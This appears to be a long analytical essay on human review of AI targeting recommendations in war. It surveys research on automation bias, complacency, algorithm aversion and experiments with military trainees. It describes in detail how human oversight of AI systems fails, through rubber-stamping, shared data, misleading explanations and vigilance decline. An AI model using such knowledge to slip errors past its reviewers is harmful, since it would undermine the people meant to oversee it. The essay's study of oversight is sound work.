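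The delay caused by human review can be a bigger problem than the staff hours it takes. Hill and Gerras argue that in high-intensity war, recommendations go out of date while they wait for approval, and each late decision holds up others. They expect people under this pressure to start approving recommendations in bundles, so that a person who is officially in the loop is in practice on the loop. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* calls a human review step both a safeguard and a possible "structural disadvantage" against an enemy that doesn't use one. That argument is strongest where seconds decide the outcome, as in cyber defence, which is where the article begins.

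Reviewers can save time by carefully checking only the most doubtful recommendations. Reviewing 200 of the 1,000 for 20 minutes each would take 67 hours, but errors among the other 800 would get no careful check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows this problem in a simulation of US food-benefit payments, in which AI flags suspicious cases for people to correct. When the AI's detection rate for detectable errors rose from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that met their target rose only from 17 to 21, and the software still could not detect some types of error. Combining the flags with ordinary review, which can find errors in cases the AI has not flagged, brought the number to 27.

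### When the reviewer relies on the same data

If a target database has an outdated record for a warehouse, a reviewer who checks the software's recommendation against that database will find that they match. The reviewer will have confirmed that the software copied the record correctly, but not that the record still describes the building accurately.

This limits the detection rate. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations come from outdated records and that the reviewer has no other source. Those 60 look just like correct recommendations, so the reviewer rejects them at the same 5% rate, which removes three. Even if the reviewer catches all 40 other errors, d is only 43%. The remaining 57 wrong targets make up about 6% of those approved, and spending more time on the same records will not reduce that share.

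*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) formalises the principle that an expert's judgement can add to what an algorithm's information could already predict only if the expert also uses information the algorithm lacks. The paper turns this into a statistical test of whether emergency-room doctors use information that a standard risk score leaves out. Armed forces could ask the same question about target reviewers if they kept records of which recommendations turned out to be wrong.

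The Minab school strike seems to fit this pattern. According to *measure what the machine does not what it means*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analysts, lawyers and commanders all approved the target, although publicly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. As far as the public record shows, none of them raised this evidence, which would have stopped the attack.

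A shared source is harder to notice when reviewers don't know where a report came from. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a report, circulated during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to examine intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and officials treated it as one (*US military AI blunder*, Hindustan Times). Military aircraft were in the air before a closer look revealed the mistake. Anyone who had taken the report as independent confirmation of the chatbot's finding would have been counting the same evidence twice.

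A reviewer who sees the same data as the software can still catch some of the software's errors in interpreting it. If software mistakes a water tank in a clear photograph for a missile, a person looking at the same photograph may notice. *Auditing for Human Expertise* compares experts with the best possible use of the data, and real software often falls short of that standard.

Evidence from another task suggests that people can catch some errors that an AI model misses. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at spotting synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between them. The correlations between people and any one model were only 0.26 to 0.34. This suggests that a second AI model may be a poorer check on the first than a person would be, even if the second model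 is as accurate as the person.

Turning that difference into better decisions is harder. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that groups of three people scored 62.5% on a set of AI-safety questions and a model scored 65.3%. Always choosing correctly between the two would have scored more than ten points higher than either. But the practical methods the researchers tried for choosing between the answers did little better than the better source alone. People and AI can also struggle with the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are difficult for AI too. None of these experiments involved targeting, where smoke, camouflage and poor images could mislead a person and a machine in the same way.

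### When review leads to more strikes

Review can make each strike less likely to be wrong and still increase the total number of wrong strikes. Suppose a commander doesn't trust the software enough to use it widely without review, and approves only 100 of its recommendations. At a 10% error rate, 10 of those strikes are wrong. The commander then adds a reviewer who catches half of the wrong recommendations and, reassured, accepts 1,000 recommendations, subject to review. The reviewer stops 50 of the 100 wrong ones, so 50 wrong strikes go ahead. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of the correct recommendations, the share of strikes that are wrong falls from 10% to about 5.5%, but the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 50.

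To keep the number of wrong strikes at 10, the reviewer would need to catch 90% of the errors. In general, if review allows a force to act on *k* times as many recommendations with the same error rate, the reviewer must catch more than 1 − 1/*k* of the errors to reduce that number.

The example assumes that review makes the larger campaign acceptable. This is plausible but hard to prove for any real war, since commanders may have other reasons to strike more. Villar argues that a human approver gives controversial targeting software a legitimacy it has not earned, because the public takes the approver's signature as a sign of due care.

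A fair comparison also depends on what the force would have done without the software. If its staff would have chosen 1,000 targets and got 15% of them wrong, 50 wrong strikes would be a large improvement on 150. The LessWrong post therefore proposes measuring how well the existing human process performs and requiring any AI component to do better. This test would show whether the software chooses targets better than people do, but not whether the force should be making ten times as many strikes.

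### Does the reviewer need to see inside the system?

Some critics doubt that anyone can properly review a system whose workings nobody understands. In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (2026), the Italian version of an essay in MIT Technology Review, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz calls human intervention in an AI-driven war an illusion for this reason. The LessWrong post, a reply to Maoz, describes the problem he raises as an "intention gap" between what the system calculates and what an overseer can understand before an attack.

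For example, software might learn to recognise weapons stores by their night-time deliveries, and so give a high score to a bakery that also gets deliveries at night. The reviewer sees a plain building and a high score, with no sign that the score depends on delivery times. Reviewers detect few such errors because the wrong recommendations look the same as the correct ones.

*measure what the machine does not what it means* argues that people can judge a system's reliability without seeing inside it. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk missile needs to know how it performs, how it fails and what rules govern its use, but not how its guidance algorithm works. For AI, the post similarly proposes publishing error rates for each component, measured under realistic conditions and against deliberate attempts to cause failures. It also suggests a small program whose only job is to flag reference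 data older than a target's last confirmed status, which it says would probably have raised a warning about Minab.

The reply is right that a reviewer can catch errors without knowing how the software works. Someone who visits the bakery, or looks at a photograph of the queue outside, can reject the recommendation without knowing anything about delivery times. Opacity is most harmful when the reviewer has no such evidence and can only judge whether the software's answer seems reasonable.

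But an average error rate helps a reviewer less than the missile comparison implies. A commander can use it to decide whether to use the system at all, but a reviewer who knows only that 10% of recommendations are wrong still can't tell which ones. Error rates for particular situations are much more useful. If tests show that 200 of the 1,000 recommendations rely on old records and contain 70 of the 100 errors, the reviewer knows where to spend those 67 hours.

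Test results also apply only to conditions like those in the test. This problem is manageable for a missile with a narrow job, but harder for general-purpose AI, which handles far more varied material. The Maven targeting system ran one such AI, Anthropic's Claude, during the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. Maoz's case for studying the inside of the system is stronger for this kind of AI. The LessWrong post also supports mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Such research might reveal the software's reliance on night-time deliveries before any test included a bakery. The reviewer, warned of this, could then check what else receives deliveries at night.

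## Why do people defer to machine recommendations?

A reviewer may approve a machine's recommendation despite having evidence that it is wrong and the time and authority to reject it. Psychologists have studied this behaviour for decades, first in control rooms and cockpits and later among doctors who use AI. They have also studied the opposite mistake, in which people reject good advice because a machine gave it. Most of their subjects have been students, pilots and doctors. The results show how people tend to treat automated advice, but we can't use them to estimate how often a target reviewer would make the same mistakes.

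### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a *commission error* when they follow wrong advice, such as a recommendation to strike a food warehouse that the software has mislabeled as a missile store. They make an *omission error* when they miss something because the software did not flag it, such as a school next to a real missile store.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on these errors in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another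 six.

Students with a computer aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed only 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges contradicted them and the correct answer was on the screen.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, according to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*. So people can defer to a machine even while underestimating its reliability. The aid helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

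Professional pilots made similar mistakes. On simulated flights, a false message warned them of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Experience reduces deference to machine recommendations but does not eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Real diagnostic software would probably make fewer mistakes than this simulated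 system, so these figures do not show how often radiologists make mistakes in practice.

Evidence from hospitals suggests a smaller but still serious effect. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases the mistake led to unnecessary drugs. Clinicians can usually examine the patient as well as the reading, which may be why they caught more errors than laboratory subjects did.

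### Complacency and falling vigilance

Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people defer to machines because they save effort where they can, work less hard when they share a task, and may treat a computer as an authority. One result from the 1999 experiment supports the second of these reasons. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had relied heavily on the aid may have explained their behaviour that way afterwards.

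*Complacency* means checking a system less than its reliability warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and affect experts as well as novices. They found that practice does not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

Training can reduce the bias. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. But students who learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. They still missed as many events that the aid did not announce as the other students did.

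Working in pairs did not help either, but the pairs shared one screen and only one person in each pair pressed the buttons. The experiment did not test two people who reach separate conclusions before comparing them, an arrangement closer to what the EU's AI Act requires for biometric matches.

Even someone who wants to keep checking may not be able to for long. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch for rare failures. Experiments dating back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Bainbridge added that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and an officer could sign approvals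 in the same way.

The decline in vigilance is among the best-established findings in this field. It applies most directly to a human on the loop, such as an operator watching an air-defence system through a quiet night. A reviewer working through a long list of proposed targets is constantly busy, so complacency is the greater danger.

Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more information into account, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The person can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. Her conclusion is too strong for a reviewer who has independent evidence about the target.

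### Lost skill and situational awareness

Operators who control a process by hand always have in their heads a picture of its current state, which researchers call *situational awareness*. Bainbridge observed that some operators came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to form it before taking over. Someone who has only been watching the automation lacks this picture and has to act on very little information if the system suddenly fails.

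Taking over from a machine is hardest when it has been doing nearly everything. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three aids for a supervisory control task. All three improved performance and reduced workload, but people using the most automated one had trouble returning to manual control.

People who rely on automation can also gradually lose their skills. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the same skills. A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, by Budzyń and colleagues, suggests that doctors who use AI can lose skills too. It compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres began using it for some patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell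 from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. If the same happens in targeting, analysts who mostly approve software's proposals may gradually lose the ability to build a case for a target themselves, and with it the ability to recognise a weak proposal.

### Anchoring, workload and stress

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called *anchoring*. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total and found several examples of this effect. In one study, by Agudo and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's assessment before making their own were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

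Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation does not always solve the problem. In medical experiments by Cabitza and colleagues, some doctors who had already made a diagnosis stuck to it when the AI disagreed. Others trusted the AI too much in later cases after it confirmed their diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall, but wrong advice misled them more.

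First impressions of the whole system also affect how much people rely on it. Nourani and colleagues found that users who first saw a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. An army that introduces software with impressive demonstrations may therefore teach its reviewers to check the software's recommendations less.

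The evidence on workload is less consistent. Researchers used to think complacency arose mainly when people had several tasks competing for their attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify. They concluded that total mental effort matters more than the number of tasks, but warned that few studies had statistically compared the bias with a control condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* later tested complexity and interruptions directly and found that neither affected the number of errors.

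The results may be mixed partly because a task's difficulty can either increase or reduce trust in the machine. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that people who find a task hard may rely more on the machine's advice, but the machine also makes more visible mistakes on hard tasks, which reduces trust. Time pressure has a clearer effect. Cao and colleagues found that people with less time for a final decision anchored more strongly on the AI's suggestion, while those with more time to study the problem beforehand trusted their own judgement more. This matters for target review because commanders often set the pace.

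Stress is harder to study, because experimenters can't expose volunteers to real danger. In one simulation in Romeo and Conti's review, people in a high-risk condition trusted an imperfect warning system more, whatever its reliability. This result is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than the many experiments showing commission and omission errors.

### Why accurate systems are harder to check

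Making the software more accurate can make people worse at catching its remaining errors. Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied (cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh helps explain why people defer to machine recommendations. Volunteers monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks by hand. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. The difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Changes in reliability seem to have reminded people that the system needed watching, while steady performance let them turn to their other tasks.

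It is partly sensible to check a reliable system less. A careful reviewer regularly finds errors when one recommendation in ten is wrong, but almost always ends up agreeing when only one in a thousand is. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people's attention to a source of information depends on its expected value and the effort needed to consult it. Checking less becomes dangerous when the rare error is catastrophic, or when conditions change and the system becomes less reliable without anyone noticing.

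The total number of wrong decisions can fall even as reviewers become more biased toward accepting a machine's recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its reviewer catches 70, so 30 get through. A better system makes only ten errors in 1,000, but its reviewer has become complacent and catches two, so eight get through. The better system is still safer, although its reviewer contributes almost nothing. But if commanders respond by acting on four times as many recommendations, 32 errors get through and the gain disappears.

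In at least one experiment, better software led to worse decisions overall. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants with good AI, poor AI or none. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of the experiment, in which recruiters with the high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than the others. This result goes further than the flight experiments, in which the aid improved overall performance, and it would need to be replicated before anyone treated it as a general rule.

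### Experiments with language models

A language model can give a wrong answer in the same fluent, confident prose as a right one. This plausibly makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested the idea directly.

Wrong advice from a language model can lead doctors to make worse diagnoses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups and gave both groups advice from a language model on six written cases. One group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and that group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. All the physicians had received training in AI, but it did not fully protect them from the errors.

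A trial with real patients was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors adopted the assessments of a chatbot that helped with referrals. The researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell from clinical notes alone which doctors had received the chatbot's help, so the doctors were apparently not copying its conclusions wholesale. But the similarity of the notes does not show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had been badly wrong.

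Written cases also leave out the work of gathering information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials have given doctors a fixed text to read, whereas doctors in a real consultation are still gathering information when the AI's advice arrives. Target reviewers are often in the same position, and early advice could influence which evidence they look for.

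### Do explanations help?

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations of a system's recommendations often make the system more acceptable to users without making users' decisions more accurate, and can even strengthen misplaced trust. Such explanations are meant to help people see when the system's reasoning is bad.

In one experiment in their review, radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the areas that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image. In targeting, a highlighted vehicle could likewise distract a reviewer from the people standing beside it.

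Complicated explanations take effort to understand, which leaves less attention for the decision itself. Simplifying them does not reliably help. In one study, explanations with little information made people more vulnerable to wrong advice than other kinds did. Offering several types of explanation did not significantly improve people's ability to spot errors either.

Slides published by NASA argue that transparency can reduce the problems people have when automation fails, because it supports their situational awareness. Much may depend on what the system reveals. An explanation can help someone find independent evidence, for instance by showing that a target record is four years old, but a list of reasons why the target scored highly mostly repeats the software's grounds for recommending the strike.

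People also need a reason to use the information. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that forced users to think before accepting advice, for example by having them make an initial decision without the AI. When the AI was wrong, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But participants trusted the designs less and preferred the simple explanations. So armed forces that choose software by asking operators which version they like could choose the one that leads to more mistakes.

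### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an automated recommendation that is correct, or more reliable than the alternative. In the experiments that popularized the term, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

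Pride in their skill can also lead people to reject automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual. Romeo and Conti suggest that experts may be especially prone to this because they are reluctant to abandon their own quick and usually accurate methods.

People's opinions of machine advice do not reliably predict whether they will follow it. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Reliance also varies with knowledge of AI. In a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge of AI tended to be averse to it, those with moderate knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and those with extensive knowledge had the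 most balanced reliance.

Sometimes people accept the advice that suits them and reject the rest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to decide which teachers' contracts to end, with the help of an algorithm's scores. Among teachers with similarly low scores, participants were more likely to act on the score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. The study found this selective adherence but no general automation bias. Two other studies in Romeo and Conti's review also found no automation bias and pointed to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. A target reviewer who already distrusts a particular community could similarly accept the software's accusations with little checking, even while closely checking results that clear people.

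Trusting a machine too little can also kill people. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is therefore a risky way to reduce over-trust, because they may also dismiss a correct warning that an intended target is a civilian.

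### Are a person and a machine better than either alone?

People both follow bad advice and reject good advice, so pairing a person with a machine does not automatically combine their strengths. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone. But they did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

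The combination of person and AI tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. To improve on a more accurate machine, a person has to know which of its answers to overrule, and in many experiments people could not tell. The losses appeared in tasks that required a decision, as target review does, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

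Later medical trials have given mixed results. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those who could consult a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. Physicians who used the model gained little of that advantage. A later trial found that GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks.

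AI can make people more accurate overall while also causing new errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that when 40 clinicians read knee scans with AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Without the AI, the clinicians would have avoided those mistakes but made a larger number of others.

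Most of these experiments measure overall accuracy, which can be misleading for targeting because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The strong reviewer in the earlier example caught nine of the ten wrong recommendations in 1,000 but also rejected about 50 correct ones. This would lower overall accuracy from 99% for the software alone to about 95%, even though the reviewer prevented nine wrongful strikes.

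## Do trained soldiers defer less?

In the most direct comparison so far, future US Army officers followed an AI's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Experiments in Israel and Australia also found military participants reluctant to rely on AI when deciding whether to attack. These results are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. They are much weaker evidence that soldiers catch a machine's errors, and none shows that training in AI explains the difference.

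### A little knowledge of AI

The comparison reuses a task from the nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds per round to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and the person could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them, and whether it was right.

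The finding that people with moderate knowledge of AI rely on it most is based on how often participants switched answers after AI advice. As scores increased on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, the estimated probability of switching rose from 20% to 25%, then fell to 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

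The curve does not measure automation bias directly, because it counts switches to the right answer and switches to the wrong one alike. Another of their analyses separates the two. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. So people who know more about AI may be better at choosing when to take its advice. But only 25 of about 9,000 people got full marks on both questions in the AI quiz, so there is little data for the top of the scale.

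Skill at the task also mattered. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong. This makes comparisons between groups that differ in both skill and training harder to interpret.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed all 529 cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations and offered a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

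The researchers measured mistakes only in the five easier rounds. In the harder ones, one of the three features that identified the aircraft was completely hidden, so participants could not check the AI's advice by eye. The researchers counted automation bias when a participant abandoned a correct answer because the AI gave a different one.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
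| AI knowledge score, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of rounds in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two pairs of figures for wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9% is 20 rounds out of 516, and the 9.0% is 143 out of 1,592. Those totals seem to include every easy round with AI advice, right or wrong. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 516. The advice was right about half the time, and in those rounds there was no wrong advice to follow. Leaving them out roughly doubles both rates.

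The regression estimates are the figures to use for how often wrong advice changes someone's mind. They are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). The regression covers 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and beliefs about AI.

Cadets as a group caught fewer than 92% of the AI's errors, even though only 8% switched to its wrong answer. Some had already misidentified the aircraft and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them. As a rough guide, suppose cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice. Then when the AI was wrong, about 23% of cadets started with the same wrong answer and another 8% switched to it. That gives a detection rate of about 69%, and most of the failures would have nothing to do with deference. The same calculation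 for civilians gives about 34%. Both figures are probably too high, since participants had no time limit during practice and saw the whole aircraft.

The figures for correct advice are harder to interpret. If about half of the advice was correct, then 44% or 45% of all rounds is roughly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets are unlikely to have disagreed with the AI that often, since most of their own answers were also correct. The count therefore seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. But they also conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and the counts do not support that. The similarity of the two percentages also does not show that cadets and civilians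 were equally averse to AI.

### Was it the training?

Each practice round had two possible answers, and civilians got 52% of the rounds right, so on average they did little better than guessing. That gave them good reason to take advice from almost anyone. Cadets could often see the answer for themselves, which may be enough to explain why they switched less.

The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores in the regression, which is some evidence that the gap isn't just a difference in skill. But five practice rounds measure skill only crudely, so the adjustment doesn't fully account for that difference.

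AI knowledge does not explain the gap either, at least in these data. Cadets scored much higher on the AI background index, but the index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Cadets may have been less likely to switch because of their general military training, the academy's selective admissions, their interest in the subject or greater skill at recognizing aircraft.

The two groups also answered at different times, civilians in 2022 and cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from a picture does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person probably still knew little about AI in 2025. The first point is good, but the second is a guess about people they did not survey. They accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect greater exposure to AI since 2022.

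To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to test the same cadets before and after it, or randomly assign some of them to receive it. Kahn and colleagues write that they "cannot definitively prove" that training made the difference, and they treat the cause as outside the paper's scope. Yet their conclusion suggests that education and training can reduce some biases in how people use AI. Defense One (2026) went further, reporting that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI "seemed to work" and that cadets were less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot". The adviser in the experiment gave a one-line identification of an aircraft. It was not a chatbot, and it offered none of the fluent argument that might make a language model persuasive.

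Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing (8.5%) as when it had not (4.6%), which looks like good judgement. Civilians switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Officers are right to ask how well a system has been tested. In this experiment, though, that information misled the cadets, because the researchers had made the tested adviser wrong just as often as the untested one, and the cadets had no way of knowing this. An officer who relies on a supplier's description of a targeting system could be in the same position.

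The advice was also wrong far more often than an army would accept, and each participant saw only ten aircraft. The experiment therefore did not test what earlier research on complacency suggests is the most dangerous situation, when a system is right hundreds of times before it makes a serious mistake.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes two experiments with a more realistic task and a much larger sample of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions. In the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they report strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage.

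Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

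This study is the best evidence against the idea that military reviewers inevitably come to approve whatever the system recommends. Its participants were military personnel, its interface resembled one in use, and its sample was more than eight times the size of West Point's. Legal scholars who treat automation bias in targeting as settled now have to explain why the study did not find it.

However, soldiers who approve fewer of the software's targets may not be better at spotting the bad ones. General wariness leads them to reject more valid targets as well as more bad ones. Whether this wariness should be called "aversion" depends on how reliable the software is compared with human intelligence officers. If the officers make fewer mistakes, preferring their information is sensible.

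The extra detail made participants as willing to trust the software as to trust people. It is also unclear whether this is an improvement. The added trust is welcome if the software is reliable, but if the detail makes wrong targets as convincing as correct ones, it removes a useful hesitation.

Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets AI can generate than about deference. In one example, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 in a day. A reviewer who rejected half of the system's proposals would still approve more than 9,000 a year. Shereshevsky argues that even if all of these strikes were lawful, the destruction could far exceed what armed forces caused when they lacked the capacity to attack every lawful target.

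### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, and decided whether to shoot a stranger who appeared. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

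Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees mostly relied on what they saw for themselves. They add that their warning that labels could be wrong may have led some trainees to ignore the labels altogether.

Trusting their own eyes sometimes led the trainees to the wrong decision. In half of the clips, a person came out of a cabin holding either a rifle or a camera. Trainees made the correct decision much less often when it was a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that in the sharper videos about 93% of decisions were correct when the person had a rifle and only about 29% when the person had a camera, meaning that most trainees shot the person with the camera. A label correctly identifying the camera could have prevented this, but the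 labels had no detectable effect. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Civilians in a comparable simulation were much easier to sway. In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants identified targets as enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then gave them random feedback on whether they were right. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian than of an enemy, so bad advice to kill may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire. The Israeli participants' reluctance to approve strikes with high collateral damage is consistent with this.

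Military training may explain the difference between the Australian trainees and these civilians, but so may the tasks, which also differed. The trainees watched a person move around for up to 20 seconds and could judge for themselves what that person was doing. Someone reviewing a target that software has picked out from phone records has nothing comparable to look at, and when the evidence is a score on a screen, confidence in their own eyes does little to keep them from deferring to the software.

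### What officers say they trust

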